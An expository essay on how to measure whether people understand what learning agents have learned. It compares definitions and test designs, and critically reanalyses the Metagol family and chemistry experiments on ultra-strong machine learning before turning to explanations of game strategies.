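# Measuring whether people can understand and use what a learning agent has learned

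## What it means to measure whether people understand a learned agent

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated road or a diagnostic task, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. Over many attempts it settles on a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some agents now beat the best human players at chess and Go, so people want to know what the agents have learned and whether any of it would help a human player, driver or doctor.

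Interpretability is the usual word for how well people can understand and use what an agent has learned, but it has no settled definition. In their survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) found that some researchers treat it as a synonym of transparency or comprehensibility, while others distinguish between the terms. The definition determines what an experimenter has to measure. She could ask people what they think of an explanation, test how well they predict the agent's behaviour, or test whether they get better at the agent's task, and these measures can give conflicting results.

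### What there is to hand over

In the standard mathematical model, the environment is in some state *s*, the policy π picks an action π(*s*), the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, and this repeats. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. In most strong agents, π is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers, and people don't learn a skill such as chess by reading those numbers.

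So researchers try to extract something shorter. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The state is two numbers, the car's position and its velocity. The policy computes a weighted sum of them for each action (pushing left, coasting and pushing right) and takes the action with the largest sum. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce its decisions without necessarily understanding the policy. Except at low speeds, it mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, and someone could work through the sums many times without noticing this.

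Knowledge from an agent can take many other forms. Verma and colleagues, whose work Puiutta and Veith describe, built a readable program that drives a simulated racing car by imitating a neural network. The program laps more slowly than the network but steers more smoothly and handles unfamiliar tracks better. Shu and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent whose skills have names, so that stacking a blue block breaks down into finding one, getting it and putting it down. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, write chess tactics as logical rules. Their rule for the fork, a standard chess tactic, is roughly to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two opposing pieces at once. They learn new rules of this sort with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover a set of positive examples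 and exclude the negative ones. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, express strategies in temporal logic, a notation for what happens before, after or until something else. The knowledge could also take the form of a flowchart, a set of recorded games or a single concept (one teachable unit of knowledge).

Most of the methods that Puiutta and Veith reviewed build a simplified copy of a complex model, and few start with a simple model. A person can understand the copy perfectly and still be wrong about the agent wherever the two differ, so an experimenter has to decide whether to test understanding of the copy or of the agent.

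### Rival definitions of interpretability

Puiutta and Veith define interpretability as the ability to extract explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts can understand them, "to, ultimately, enable them to predict a model's behaviour". One of the older definitions they considered, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, asks only that a system explain itself in terms a human can understand, which gives an experimenter nothing to check. An experimenter can check prediction by showing people a situation, asking what the agent will do, and counting the right answers.

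Krishnan and colleagues quote this definition, but their problem, which they call strategy synthesis, requires more than being able to predict an agent's moves. The goal is to automatically learn sequences of game actions in a form that a player can understand, so that the player's mental model of the game (their working picture of how it behaves) changes and their results measurably improve. Donald Michie had set a similar requirement decades earlier with what he named ultra-strong machine learning, whose output has to improve the performance of the people who study it.

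Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, leave the mental model out altogether. They define interpretability relative to a recipient, which may be a person or just a simple program, and they look only at how many errors the recipient makes before and after receiving some information. A procedure for conveying information is δ-interpretable if

error after ≤ δ × error before

where both errors are averages over some chosen set of tasks. A δ of 0 means that the information eliminated every error and a δ of 1 that the error rate did not rise. The recipient also has to remain the same kind of thing throughout. If it is a linear model, the information may change its weights but may not turn it into a neural network.

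They argue that an outside observer has no other way to tell whether anything was communicated. They compare the observer to a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after a lesson. They accept that the child may do worse after the lesson, in which case δ is above 1 and they call the teacher "interpretable but bad". Some of the δ values in their paper are above 1, though the learners are machines. A simple classifier was 74.1% accurate with random example images of handwritten digits but only 70.1% accurate with images chosen by one method, so its error rose from 25.9% to 29.9% and δ was 1.15.

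This is partly reasonable, because a student who faithfully applies bad advice has understood it. But the definition sets no upper limit on δ, so every procedure is δ-interpretable for some δ as long as the reader made any errors initially. Only the value of δ is informative, and even that is ambiguous. A δ of 1.2 could come from a reader who understood harmful advice or from one who misunderstood good advice. A δ of exactly 1 could come from gibberish or from a clear statement of what the reader already knew. Dhurandhar and colleagues have defined something closer to usefulness than to understanding.

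Their human examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. The best one reuses an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which 47 students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a patient had a certain disease. Students got 97% right with the machine's rules written as a decision set (separate if-then rules) and 82% with a decision list (a chain of rules to read in order). Dhurandhar and colleagues divide the error rates, 3% and 18%, by 50% to get δ values of 0.06 and 0.36. That 50% is the error rate expected from pure guessing, not a measured one. If students with no rules at all would have got 70% right from everyday knowledge of symptoms, the values would be 0.10 and 0.60. The decision set would still help more, but the decision list's benefit would look much smaller.

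In another example, the recipient was a single semiconductor engineer. He read a list of at most four rules that a program had extracted from data on 8,926 wafers, found and fixed a problem with some gas flows, and his yield rose from 80% to 81% (δ = 0.95). That gain may well be worth a lot of money, but it comes from one engineer and one factory process, with nothing to compare against. In a third example, on predicting diabetes, the results table lists a human as the recipient, but the δ of 0.4 is based on how closely two decision trees matched a more complex model, not on any person's score.

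Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, proposed a similar measure a year earlier, first for machines. Agent A sends agent B a limited amount of information, and the improvement in B's performance, on one task or a range of them, measures how successful the "transfer of understanding" was. The limit presumably matters because A could otherwise send its whole policy. Weller then suggests the same measure for people, giving the example of the tip "try to control the center", which helps a beginner at chess. This is attractive because the experimenter only has to record the improvement and can avoid the difficult task of quantifying what is going on in the beginner's head.

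But the score does not show whether the beginner knows why the centre matters, when to ignore the tip, or what move a strong engine would make in the same position. A beginner who applies the tip by rote will look the same as one who understands it until a position comes up where the tip is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Weller mentions two stricter tests, based on sayings attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman. One is to see whether the person can rebuild the system with some expert help. The other is to have the person explain it to a newcomer and then test the newcomer. Both tests give observable signs of understanding beyond performance on the task.

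### Asking people

One source of evidence is people's subjective judgement of the information, most commonly collected with a rating scale. Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) read a language model's written reasoning, then rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether they had understood it and could follow each step without confusion. At the end, they answered questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, about how mentally demanding the task was and how hard they had to work. In satisfaction questionnaires, people similarly judge whether an explanation was detailed or useful enough.

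Other studies measure trust. In *ReShap* (2026), participants watched pairs of gameplay clips, one from an agent's original policy and one from a more readable substitute, and rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each agent's decisions. Trust is different from interpretability, because a person can trust an agent whose play looks competent without knowing the rule behind it.

A neater design replaces absolute ratings with comparisons. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people first practised a packing puzzle, then saw two solutions side by side and answered the question "Which solution is easier to understand?" with definitely left, slightly left, slightly right or definitely right. Participants don't have to agree on what a 4 out of 5 means, and since both solutions were equally good, differences in quality could not sway the answer. The drawback is that the comparison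 is only relative, so people might find both solutions baffling.

Recording people's confidence in each answer is useful because the experimenter can then compare it with their accuracy. An explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate has done some harm, and the experimenter needs both measures to detect it.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that their field relies far too heavily on users' ratings, which they say measure only opinions. The answers may change with the wording of the question and with who is answering, and researchers routinely call an explanation successful because of its ratings without testing whether it serves its purpose. For instance, Wai and Geng (2024) condensed the actions of agents playing StarCraft into high-level strategies, and their evidence that the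 results are comprehensible is a user study of perceived explainability.

Weller recounts a well-known 1978 experiment that suggests why this could mislead. Langer and colleagues had researchers try to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% when they gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The parallel is loose, because these people were granting a favour and not rating an explanation, but Weller reasonably worries that a company could give its users an empty explanation to soothe them.

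Ratings are still useful. Two explanations might produce the same test scores while one of them leaves readers exhausted, and only a workload question would detect that. Gyevnar and Towers themselves want ratings alongside objective measures, although researchers disagree about whether to keep ratings.

### Testing people

Researchers use the word "objective" in different ways, which causes some confusion. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "objective assessment" only for measures that involve no people, such as the reward an agent collects. Gyevnar and Towers use "objective" to mean observable human behaviour, which is the useful sense for this subject. In this sense, objective performance is how well people do on a task with answers that an experimenter can score.

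Such tasks come in two kinds. In an application test, people do the agent's task themselves, using what they were given. In a prediction test, they say what the agent will do or what it is trying to achieve.

Gyevnar and Towers catalogue the prediction tests using a small grid world in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons. In the simplest test, participants predict the soldier's next action. This is easy to score, but the action can also be easy to guess, and since an agent may take thousands of actions in pursuit of a goal, predicting one may reveal little about its plan. Researchers can instead train several agents on different rewards and ask participants which goal a given soldier has, such as protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. Participants can also predict sub-goals, which fall between actions and goals, but someone has to label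 these by hand because there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Another test is to have participants say what would have to change in the scene for the soldier to act differently. In all of these tests, the explanation must not contain the answer, which rules out some good explanations. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing the answers, which is easy to do but gives very noisy data.

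Whether people can consult the explanation during a test greatly affects what the test measures. In the other half of the *ReShap* study, participants had the readable policy in front of them and used it to work out which action an agent would take in selected situations from Atari games. This measures whether people can follow the policy, but not whether they would remember any of it the next day.

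*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) shows how much an application test can record. Players made ten moves through a network of rewards. Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most 2,000 points, while accepting three early losses of 50 made possible seven gains of 400 and a total of 2,650. The researchers recorded the score and whether each move matched what the trained machine would have done from the same point. With help from three trained annotators, they also coded 2,310 written descriptions for any sign that the player had recognised the loss strategy. Only separate measures can detect when a player's actions and understanding differ, since a player might take the losses by imitation without being able to say why, or describe the strategy correctly but carry it out badly.

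Doing well on one sort of test does not imply doing well on the other. The person with the MountainCar sums and a calculator would predict the agent's actions perfectly but might drive the car badly. The beginner who tries to control the centre plays better chess but cannot predict an engine's moves. Some agents depend on calculation or reflexes that no human has, so people can know what such an agent will do and still be unable to do it themselves.

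Another, more basic reason is that the tests have different criteria for a correct answer. An answer is correct on a prediction test if it matches what the agent does, and on an application test if the task rewards it. So when the agent makes a mistake, the correct answer on the prediction test is wrong on the application test.

### Why computed measures don't replace people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers calculate a proxy instead. Kohler and colleagues make the most careful case for this. They propose two proxies for simulatability, Zachary Lipton's term for how easily a person could work through a model by hand. One is the time a computer needs to work out one action, and the other is the size of the policy in bytes. They produce roughly 40,000 small policies to measure, and rewrite each one as plain step-by-step Python to keep the comparison fair.

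The two stand-ins rank the interpretability of policies differently. Decision trees score better than neural networks on computing time, but a small network can score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A tree follows only one branch to reach a decision, but someone who wants to read the whole tree has to read every branch. Kohler and colleagues regard this difference as a nuance that their method captures, and it fits Lipton's earlier argument. But it also means that we can't say which policy is more interpretable until we specify what the reader is supposed to do, and then we might as well test readers on that task.

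They checked their method against the broad conclusions of earlier user studies but recruited no participants. The stand-ins would be wrong in some cases. For example, writing "velocity" instead of "s[1]" makes a program longer in bytes but much easier to read.

Similarly, Krishnan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to evaluate whether a learned strategy fits a player's mental model. They propose measuring the model's size and its number of "cognitive chunks" instead, both of which other researchers have found to correlate with interpretability. They leave testing whether the strategies measurably improve anyone's play to future work. The plan is older than the paper's online date of October 2026 suggests. The paper cites nothing later than 2023, and a companion paper that went online the same month, Krishnan and Martens's *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*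 (2022), has a 2022 copyright line.

Krishnan and Martens measured the quality of the advice. They ran seven tactics over 325,830 positions from online games and recorded how often each one applied and how far its suggested moves fell short of a chess engine's choice. The fork rule applied in 32% of positions. Its moves had an average shortfall of 4.67 when judged by a beginner-level version of Maia, an engine trained to play like a human, compared with 8.28 for random legal moves. When judged by Stockfish 14, a very strong engine, the fork's average shortfall was 676, compared with 328 for random moves, and all seven tactics did worse than random. A player who learned these rules perfectly and followed them whenever they applied might well be a case of "interpretable but bad".

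As a next step, they proposed adding the tactics to Maia, as a "human proxy", and seeing whether it won more games. This would be a reasonable way to test the tactics, but it wouldn't test whether people can learn them. An engine applies a rule flawlessly as soon as a programmer adds it, whereas a person has to spot the pattern in the middle of a game.

A newer shortcut is to have a large language model do the judging. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compared a model's scores with 400 judgements from 15 crowd workers and found a correlation of 0.497, so either set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The paper concludes that the model partially captures human interpretability, which seems right. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) is stricter, treating human evaluation as the gold standard and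 model judges as valid only to the extent that they agree strongly with people.

The sensible way to use a computed measure is probably as in *Unpacking Interpretability*, where the researchers stated in advance which properties of a solution they expected to matter, then checked them against what people preferred. Even there, the properties predict people's preferences rather than their performance.

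### An invented experiment

In an invented example, an experimenter wants to teach people a board game that an agent has mastered. She divides her volunteers at random into three groups and gives them all the same amount of time. The control group only practises, the second group practises and reads explanation A, and the third practises and reads explanation B. Everyone then answers the same test questions, and those who read an explanation rate its clarity out of 7.

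| Group | Test score | Gain over control | Error ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | – | – | – |
| Explanation A | 65% | 15 points | 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70 | 4 out of 7 |
| Explanation B | 50% | 0 points | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00 | 6 out of 7 |

The error ratio is the δ of Dhurandhar and colleagues, with the control group's error as the "before" figure. It is best to report it with the raw scores because it depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 80% to 95% is also a gain of 15 points, but it gives a ratio of 0.25.

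If the experimenter had collected only ratings, she would recommend B. If she had collected only scores, she would recommend A without learning that its readers thought it middling, which could matter a great deal once nobody is paying them to finish it. She also can't tell from the scores what went wrong with B. Its readers may have wrongly believed they understood, or they may have understood something that practice had already taught them. A prediction test would help. If B's readers predict the agent's moves better than the control group does, they have learned something about the agent that doesn't help them play.

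Without the control group, the 65% would mean little. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people can often complete a task without an explanation, and that they also improve with practice. The best comparison is therefore a self-learning control, a group that gets the same examples or the same practice time but not the machine's explanation. For prediction tests, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, likewise recommends comparing people's accuracy with a no-explanation baseline.

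A pre-test helps correct for chance differences between random groups, which are especially likely when the groups are small. Suppose A's readers had scored 55% before the lesson and the control group 45%. Then A's readers improved by 10 points and the control group by 5, so the explanation added about 5 points, not the full 15-point difference in final scores.

The number of participants matters for the same reason. If individual scores in this invented experiment have a standard deviation of 15 points, then with five people in each group the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 9.5 points, and a gap of 15 could easily be due to chance. With twenty in each group, the standard error falls to about 4.7 points, and a gap of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants' backgrounds also matter, since an explanation that is obvious to a machine learning researcher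 may be unclear to a doctor, or vice versa.

Finally, the test questions should be ones that readers did not see while studying. Otherwise readers could answer from memory, and the experimenter could not tell whether they had learned a rule they can apply or a list of answers. It would also be wise to include a few positions where the explanation's advice is wrong, since these distinguish readers who know why the advice works from those who just follow it.

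## Rules learned from examples and taught to people

Donald Michie published three criteria for machine learning in 1988, the hardest of which is his ultra-strong requirement. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to get better at handling later data. A neural network that recognises handwriting meets only this criterion. A system meets the strong criterion if it can also "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form", for instance as written rules. A program that prints ten pages of correct but unreadable rules meets the strong criterion. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that communication to be "operationally effective".

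"Operationally effective" can be interpreted in different ways. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), who quote the phrase in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, take it to mean that the user understands the update and its consequences. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), the same five researchers, require more strictly that people do better than they would by studying the training data alone. The stricter reading is more useful because it determines which control group an experiment needs. A later paper with almost the same title, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), adds that the improvement must appear on new examples.

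Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test the criterion, and by then most of the field had dropped comprehensibility from its definitions. In a lecture for his course *Inductive Programming*, Muggleton (2024) contrasts Michie's definition, which combines accuracy and comprehensibility, with Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, which uses accuracy alone. Researchers could measure accuracy by counting errors, but they had no agreed way to measure whether a person understood what a machine had learned. Schmid and colleagues add that the narrower definition favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. This is how symbolic researchers explain the decline of their own approach, and it leaves out how well the statistical methods worked.

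### Reading a learned rule

An inductive logic programming (ILP) system works from known facts as well as positive and negative examples of a relation. Muggleton and colleagues give a small program of three rules, written in the programming language Prolog. The first rule is:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma between two relations means "and". In English, the rule is "X is p to Y if X is p1 to somebody, Z, and Z is p1 to Y". The other two rules make X p1 to Y if X is Y's father or if X is Y's mother. So p1 means parent and p means grandparent. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(john,harry) is true.

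Names of relations, such as "father", are called predicates. The facts contain "father" and "mother" but not p1, which the system made up because it shortens the program. Metagol, the ILP system in these experiments, does this predicate invention by filling in rule templates. It can put a new predicate in a slot and then learn what it means. Nothing in the data connects the new predicate with the English word "parent", so a reader has to make the connection. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public if everyone in the population already knows it, and private otherwise.

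### Comprehensibility as a test score

Their definition borrows from school reading tests, in which children read a short passage and answer questions, some of which require an inference. To measure how comprehensible a program P is to a population S, an experimenter lets people from S study P for a short time, takes it away, and asks them to apply it to randomly chosen examples they have not seen before. Their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility, written C(S,P).

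Comprehensibility in this sense depends on both the program and the population tested. It is measured as people's accuracy, without the "before" measurement that Dhurandhar and colleagues require, so any program will look comprehensible if people already know the answers. Muggleton and colleagues therefore add two more measures, people's accuracy after studying only the examples and their accuracy after studying the program that a machine learned from those examples. Ultra-strong learning requires the second accuracy to be higher than the first.

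They also define four things that might go along with comprehensibility:

- Inspection time is how long people study the program before using it.
- Recognition is how often people give a private predicate its correct public name.
- Naming time is how long they take to come up with a name.
- Textual complexity is the number of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the program, counting repeats.

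The grandparent program above has a textual complexity of 21. Without p1, it needs four separate rules (father's father, mother's father and so on) and its complexity rises to 36.

### The family experiment

Schmid and colleagues tested the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. They piloted the questions on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, all strong in Prolog. Thirteen answered every question correctly regardless of version, so the pilot couldn't show a difference between versions. But about a third of the students made notes, and some worked out names for p and p1 before answering, although nobody had told them to.

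The main experiment, in April 2016, used cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one Prolog course. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to over half the questions, leaving 78. For each relation, the students saw a family tree, a list of facts and the program. They then answered five true-or-false questions, such as whether p(bill,bob) holds, and two questions asking which people satisfy a query such as p(X,bob).

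The researchers varied three things. Half the students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, and the rest saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes. Every student had the invented predicate p1 for two of the four relations but not for the other two. Some students had to name the relation before answering the questions, and others had to name it afterwards.

The table combines the reported scores, out of 7, with symbol counts worked out from the printed programs.

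| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Named correctly | Score if named correctly | Score if named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students given familiar names had higher average scores on all four relations. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03) and was close to significant for great-grandparent (p = 0.069).

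The grandfather program without p1 correctly defines X as the father of Y's father or mother. The printed program with p1 instead requires X to be a parent of Y's father, which wrongly includes the father's mother and excludes the mother's father. If the students saw this version, about half of them studied a different relation from the rest. This could explain why fewer people named grandfather correctly than grandparent, and why the effect of familiar names on grandfather depended on whether p1 was present (p = 0.017). The error may be only a misprint, but it casts doubt on the only significant effect of names in the experiment.

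The evidence on invented predicates is weaker still. Schmid and colleagues expected them to help most with great-grandparent, where the invented predicate p1 cuts the program to a quarter of its length. They found a benefit there only when the names were anonymous and the naming question came last, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). That comparison probably involved about ten students in each group. The researchers call the hypothesis partially confirmed, which is a stronger conclusion than this result supports.

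Textual complexity is a poor general guide to difficulty. Averaged over all participants, great-grandparent had the highest score, about 6.2 out of 7, despite having by far the longest program. Ancestor had one of the shorter programs and the lowest score, about 4.2. Its definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some ancestor of Y. Readers have to apply this rule repeatedly while keeping track of where they are, and counting symbols doesn't measure that effort.

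However, all students saw the relations in the same order. Ancestor came last, and the researchers acknowledge that tiredness or boredom may have lowered scores on it. Great-grandparent came third and may have benefited from practice. Several years later, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) still described the effect of the order in which people encounter concepts as unexplored.

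Two hypotheses had more support. Students who took longer tended to score lower (r = −0.38), although time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores. The recorded time also included answering all seven questions, so it was not a measure of inspection time as defined. For each of the four relations, students who named it correctly scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly.

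Having to look for a name before answering the questions gave no general advantage, which surprised the researchers. Finding the name may therefore not be what helps people understand the rule. Able students may be good at both naming and answering, or answering the questions may help them find the name. The last of the four hypotheses was that people who are slow to name a relation usually get it wrong. The pattern appeared for every relation except ancestor but was rarely significant, and the researchers count the hypothesis as partially confirmed.

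### The chemistry experiment

Everyone in Osnabrück already knew what a grandparent was, so the family experiment could not show a machine teaching anybody something new. For the second experiment, in December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Students had to imagine that they worked in a laboratory and had observed two kinds of reaction, q1 and q2, that turn one substance into another. They saw 21 such observations, along with a list of pairs of substances that were or were not linked by an "exothermic" (heat-releasing) chain of reactions. Metagol learned four rules from this material. The first was:

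```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

In words, the pair X and Y is exothermic if one q1 reaction turns X into some substance Z and another q1 reaction turns Z into Y. The other three rules had the same form but different pairs of reactions: q1 then q2, q2 then q2, and q2 then q1. Together the four rules mean that a pair is exothermic if a chain of exactly two reactions, of either kind, leads from X to Y.

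The 43 participants were cognitive science undergraduates with a good grounding in Prolog and logic. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The examples-first group (22 people) studied the observations and examples, tried to write down the rule, took a seven-question test, then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The rules-only group (21 people) did an unrelated task meant to take similar time and effort, then saw the rules and took the test once.

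Only one of the 22 students found the rule unaided. Nine did not try, and twelve gave wrong answers. One student wrote only the last of the four rules, which covers two of the five positive examples in the printed materials. Another described pairs that were not exothermic and treated everything else as exothermic, including two pairs that the examples had ruled out.

| Test | People | Mean score out of 7 | Standard deviation |
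|---|---|---|---|
| Examples-first group, after examples only | 21 | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| Examples-first group, after seeing the rules | 21 | 5.24 | 1.92 |
| Rules-only group, after seeing the rules | 21 | 4.33 | 2.39 |

The scores exclude the student who found the rule and had full marks on both tests. Including them would raise the examples-only average to just 2.0. The improvement from 1.76 to 5.24 was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Muggleton and colleagues report that it confirmed their main hypothesis. They call the result a world first, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still credits them with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

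### What the order of the tests controls for

The examples-first group saw the examples before the rules and took the test twice, so some of its improvement could have come from practice with the questions or extra time with the reactions. Neither explains why the rules-only group averaged 4.33 on its first attempt, compared with 1.76 for the examples-first group on its first attempt. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, but from the means and standard deviations the gap is between three and four standard errors, so the rules did help.

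The benefit looks smaller in the comparison between groups, where the error ratio is 0.51, than within the examples-first group, where it is 0.34. The between-group comparison is fairer because neither group had practised.

The researchers had also predicted that struggling with the examples first would make no difference once people had the rules. They found no significant difference (p = 0.119) and took this as support, but it is weak support with 21 people in each group. The examples-first group scored 0.91 points higher, and the data are compatible with a true advantage of about two points, or with none. A third group that studied the examples before each test and never saw the rules would have shown how much a second attempt alone improves scores.

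A bigger concern is that the students who had only the examples averaged 1.76, while someone who guessed at random on all seven questions, never ticking "don't know", would average 3. Many of these students must have ticked "don't know" or followed a wrong rule. If many ticked "don't know", some of the improvement reflects people's willingness to answer rather than their ability to answer correctly. The researchers excluded people who mostly answered "don't know" from the family experiment, but they mention no such exclusion here. The rules-only group scored only 1.33 points above random guessing, which is about two and a half standard errors.

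The choice of questions makes this worse. In the published grandparent questions, four of the five true-or-false answers are "true", and the correct answer to the other two is the option listing the most people. Somebody who understood nothing but always chose "true" and the option listing the most people would get 6 out of 7, more than either group averaged with the rules. The chemistry questions had the same structure, so they probably had the same weakness. A random sample, which the definition calls for, would instead favor answering "false" every time. That would be right 94% of the time, because only 16 of the 272 ordered pairs of people in the family tree are grandparent and grandchild. A test with equal numbers of true and false answers would have avoided both problems.

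### Following a rule and understanding it

Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained. The chemistry relation is an odd example, because it is the grandparent relation, which small children pick up. It was hard to discover because the disguise kept students from using what they knew about families. Telling them that the substances form a family tree might have helped as much as the rules did, or more. The students also had very little time, since the whole session was held during a lecture and took about 20 minutes.

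The word "understand" can also mean different things. One student can answer every question by going through the four rules and looking for matching pairs of reactions in the list. Another might notice that the four rules cover every combination of q1 and q2, and just count two steps. Both would score 7, but only the second could explain the rule to a friend or say what would happen if somebody discovered a third kind of reaction.

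The definition requires people to answer without seeing the program again, which is meant to limit mechanical rule-following. The family experiment did not meet this condition, because the program was on the screen again when students reached the first question. It is unclear from the description of the chemistry experiment whether the rules stayed visible. If they did, the experiment measured whether people trained in Prolog can carry out a Prolog program by hand, much as a person with a calculator can work through the sums in the MountainCar policy.

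There is some sign that students in the family experiment applied the rule mechanically. Those who gave great-grandparent the wrong name still averaged 5.78 out of 7, although the predictable answers may also have helped them. For the chemistry experiment, the simplest remedy would have been to ask people to state the rule in their own words after seeing it. The researchers asked the examples-first group to write a rule before seeing Metagol's, but nobody had to write one afterwards.

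The results also provide little evidence about people who cannot read Prolog. Schmid and colleagues noticed that the expert Imperial students gained nothing from familiar names, while the less experienced Osnabrück students seemed to gain something. They suggest that novices might show stronger or different effects.

### From classifying to acting

A classification rule gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas an agent's policy selects an action. A classification rule can help choose actions if it defines the relation "move M is good in position S", as the fork rule does in chess. People could then study the rule and classify moves instead of chemicals. But several moves, or none, may count as good in the same position, and the player still has to pick one. The player also has to notice that the rule applies. Participants in Osnabrück didn't have to do this because each question named the relation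 it was about.

Mistakes also do more harm in a sequence of actions. A student who misclassifies one pair of substances loses one point, and the next question is unaffected. A player who makes a wrong third move has to continue from a position that following the rule might never have led to. Many useful ideas about games are also recursive, because a position is winning if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. If the low ancestor scores came from recursion rather than fatigue, people may find an agent's strategies considerably harder to learn than a two-step relation.

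Metagol's rules were also exactly right, so a student who copied the machine was always correct. This meant the same score served as both a prediction test and an application test. Most agents make some mistakes, and Muggleton and colleagues note that their main hypothesis will hold only when the machine learning is effective.

Even correct rules might make people worse at a task if the rules are too complicated to apply. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility with games, where people have to choose moves. They knew of no earlier work that had examined it.

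## Learned strategies that helped or harmed the people taught them

To tell help from harm, Ai and colleagues compare people who study a machine's explanation with a self-learning control. They call the difference in scores the explanatory effect:

```
explanatory effect = C_ex − C
```

C is the average accuracy, on new material, of people who studied only a set of training examples. C_ex is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation of the rules the machine learned from those examples. Both are for the same task, such as finding moves that win a game in two turns, and for people from the same population.

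Suppose self-learners answer 3 out of 5 questions correctly on average and people taught by the machine answer 3.5. Their accuracies are 0.60 and 0.70, so the explanatory effect is 0.10. An explanation must have a positive effect to be beneficial, but that isn't enough, because small groups could easily differ by this much through chance alone. The follow-up paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, therefore requires a t-test or similar test before an effect is called beneficial or harmful.

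A negative value means people would have done better with the examples alone. They might have misread a correct rule, remembered only half of it, or spent so much effort on it that they neglected the examples.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The researchers first taught ordinary noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found no consistent effect in any of the three samples. The adults already knew the game, so they had little to learn from an explanation, and the researchers thought the amount of information had overwhelmed the pupils.

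They then designed the Island Game. The board has three islands with three territories each, and each territory carries one or more resource symbols, such as water or fish. Players take turns claiming territories, and win by holding all three on an island or all three with the same resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses correspond to islands and the other five to resources. Every position and move in one game has a counterpart in the other, but the players can't see the lines, and "take the centre" means nothing to them. This leaves them room to improve at a game for which the researchers know the best moves.

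### From winning play to text and pictures

The learner, MIPlain, is an ILP system that learns by playing noughts and crosses. Its predecessor, MIGO, learned only from positive examples, in games against an optimal opponent. MIPlain also searches the games it drew or lost for moves to use as negative examples. The researchers gave it ways to generate legal moves, recognise a won board and count pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, which threatens a win on the next turn.

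In English, MIPlain's rules for the first player are:

- **Win in one:** make a move that wins immediately.
- **Win in two:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **Win in three:** make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, where your opponent's reply leaves you with no pairs but in a position to use the win-in-two rule.

The win-in-two rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs and has no threat of their own to carry out first. In the win-in-three rule, the single pair forces the opponent to use a turn to block it.

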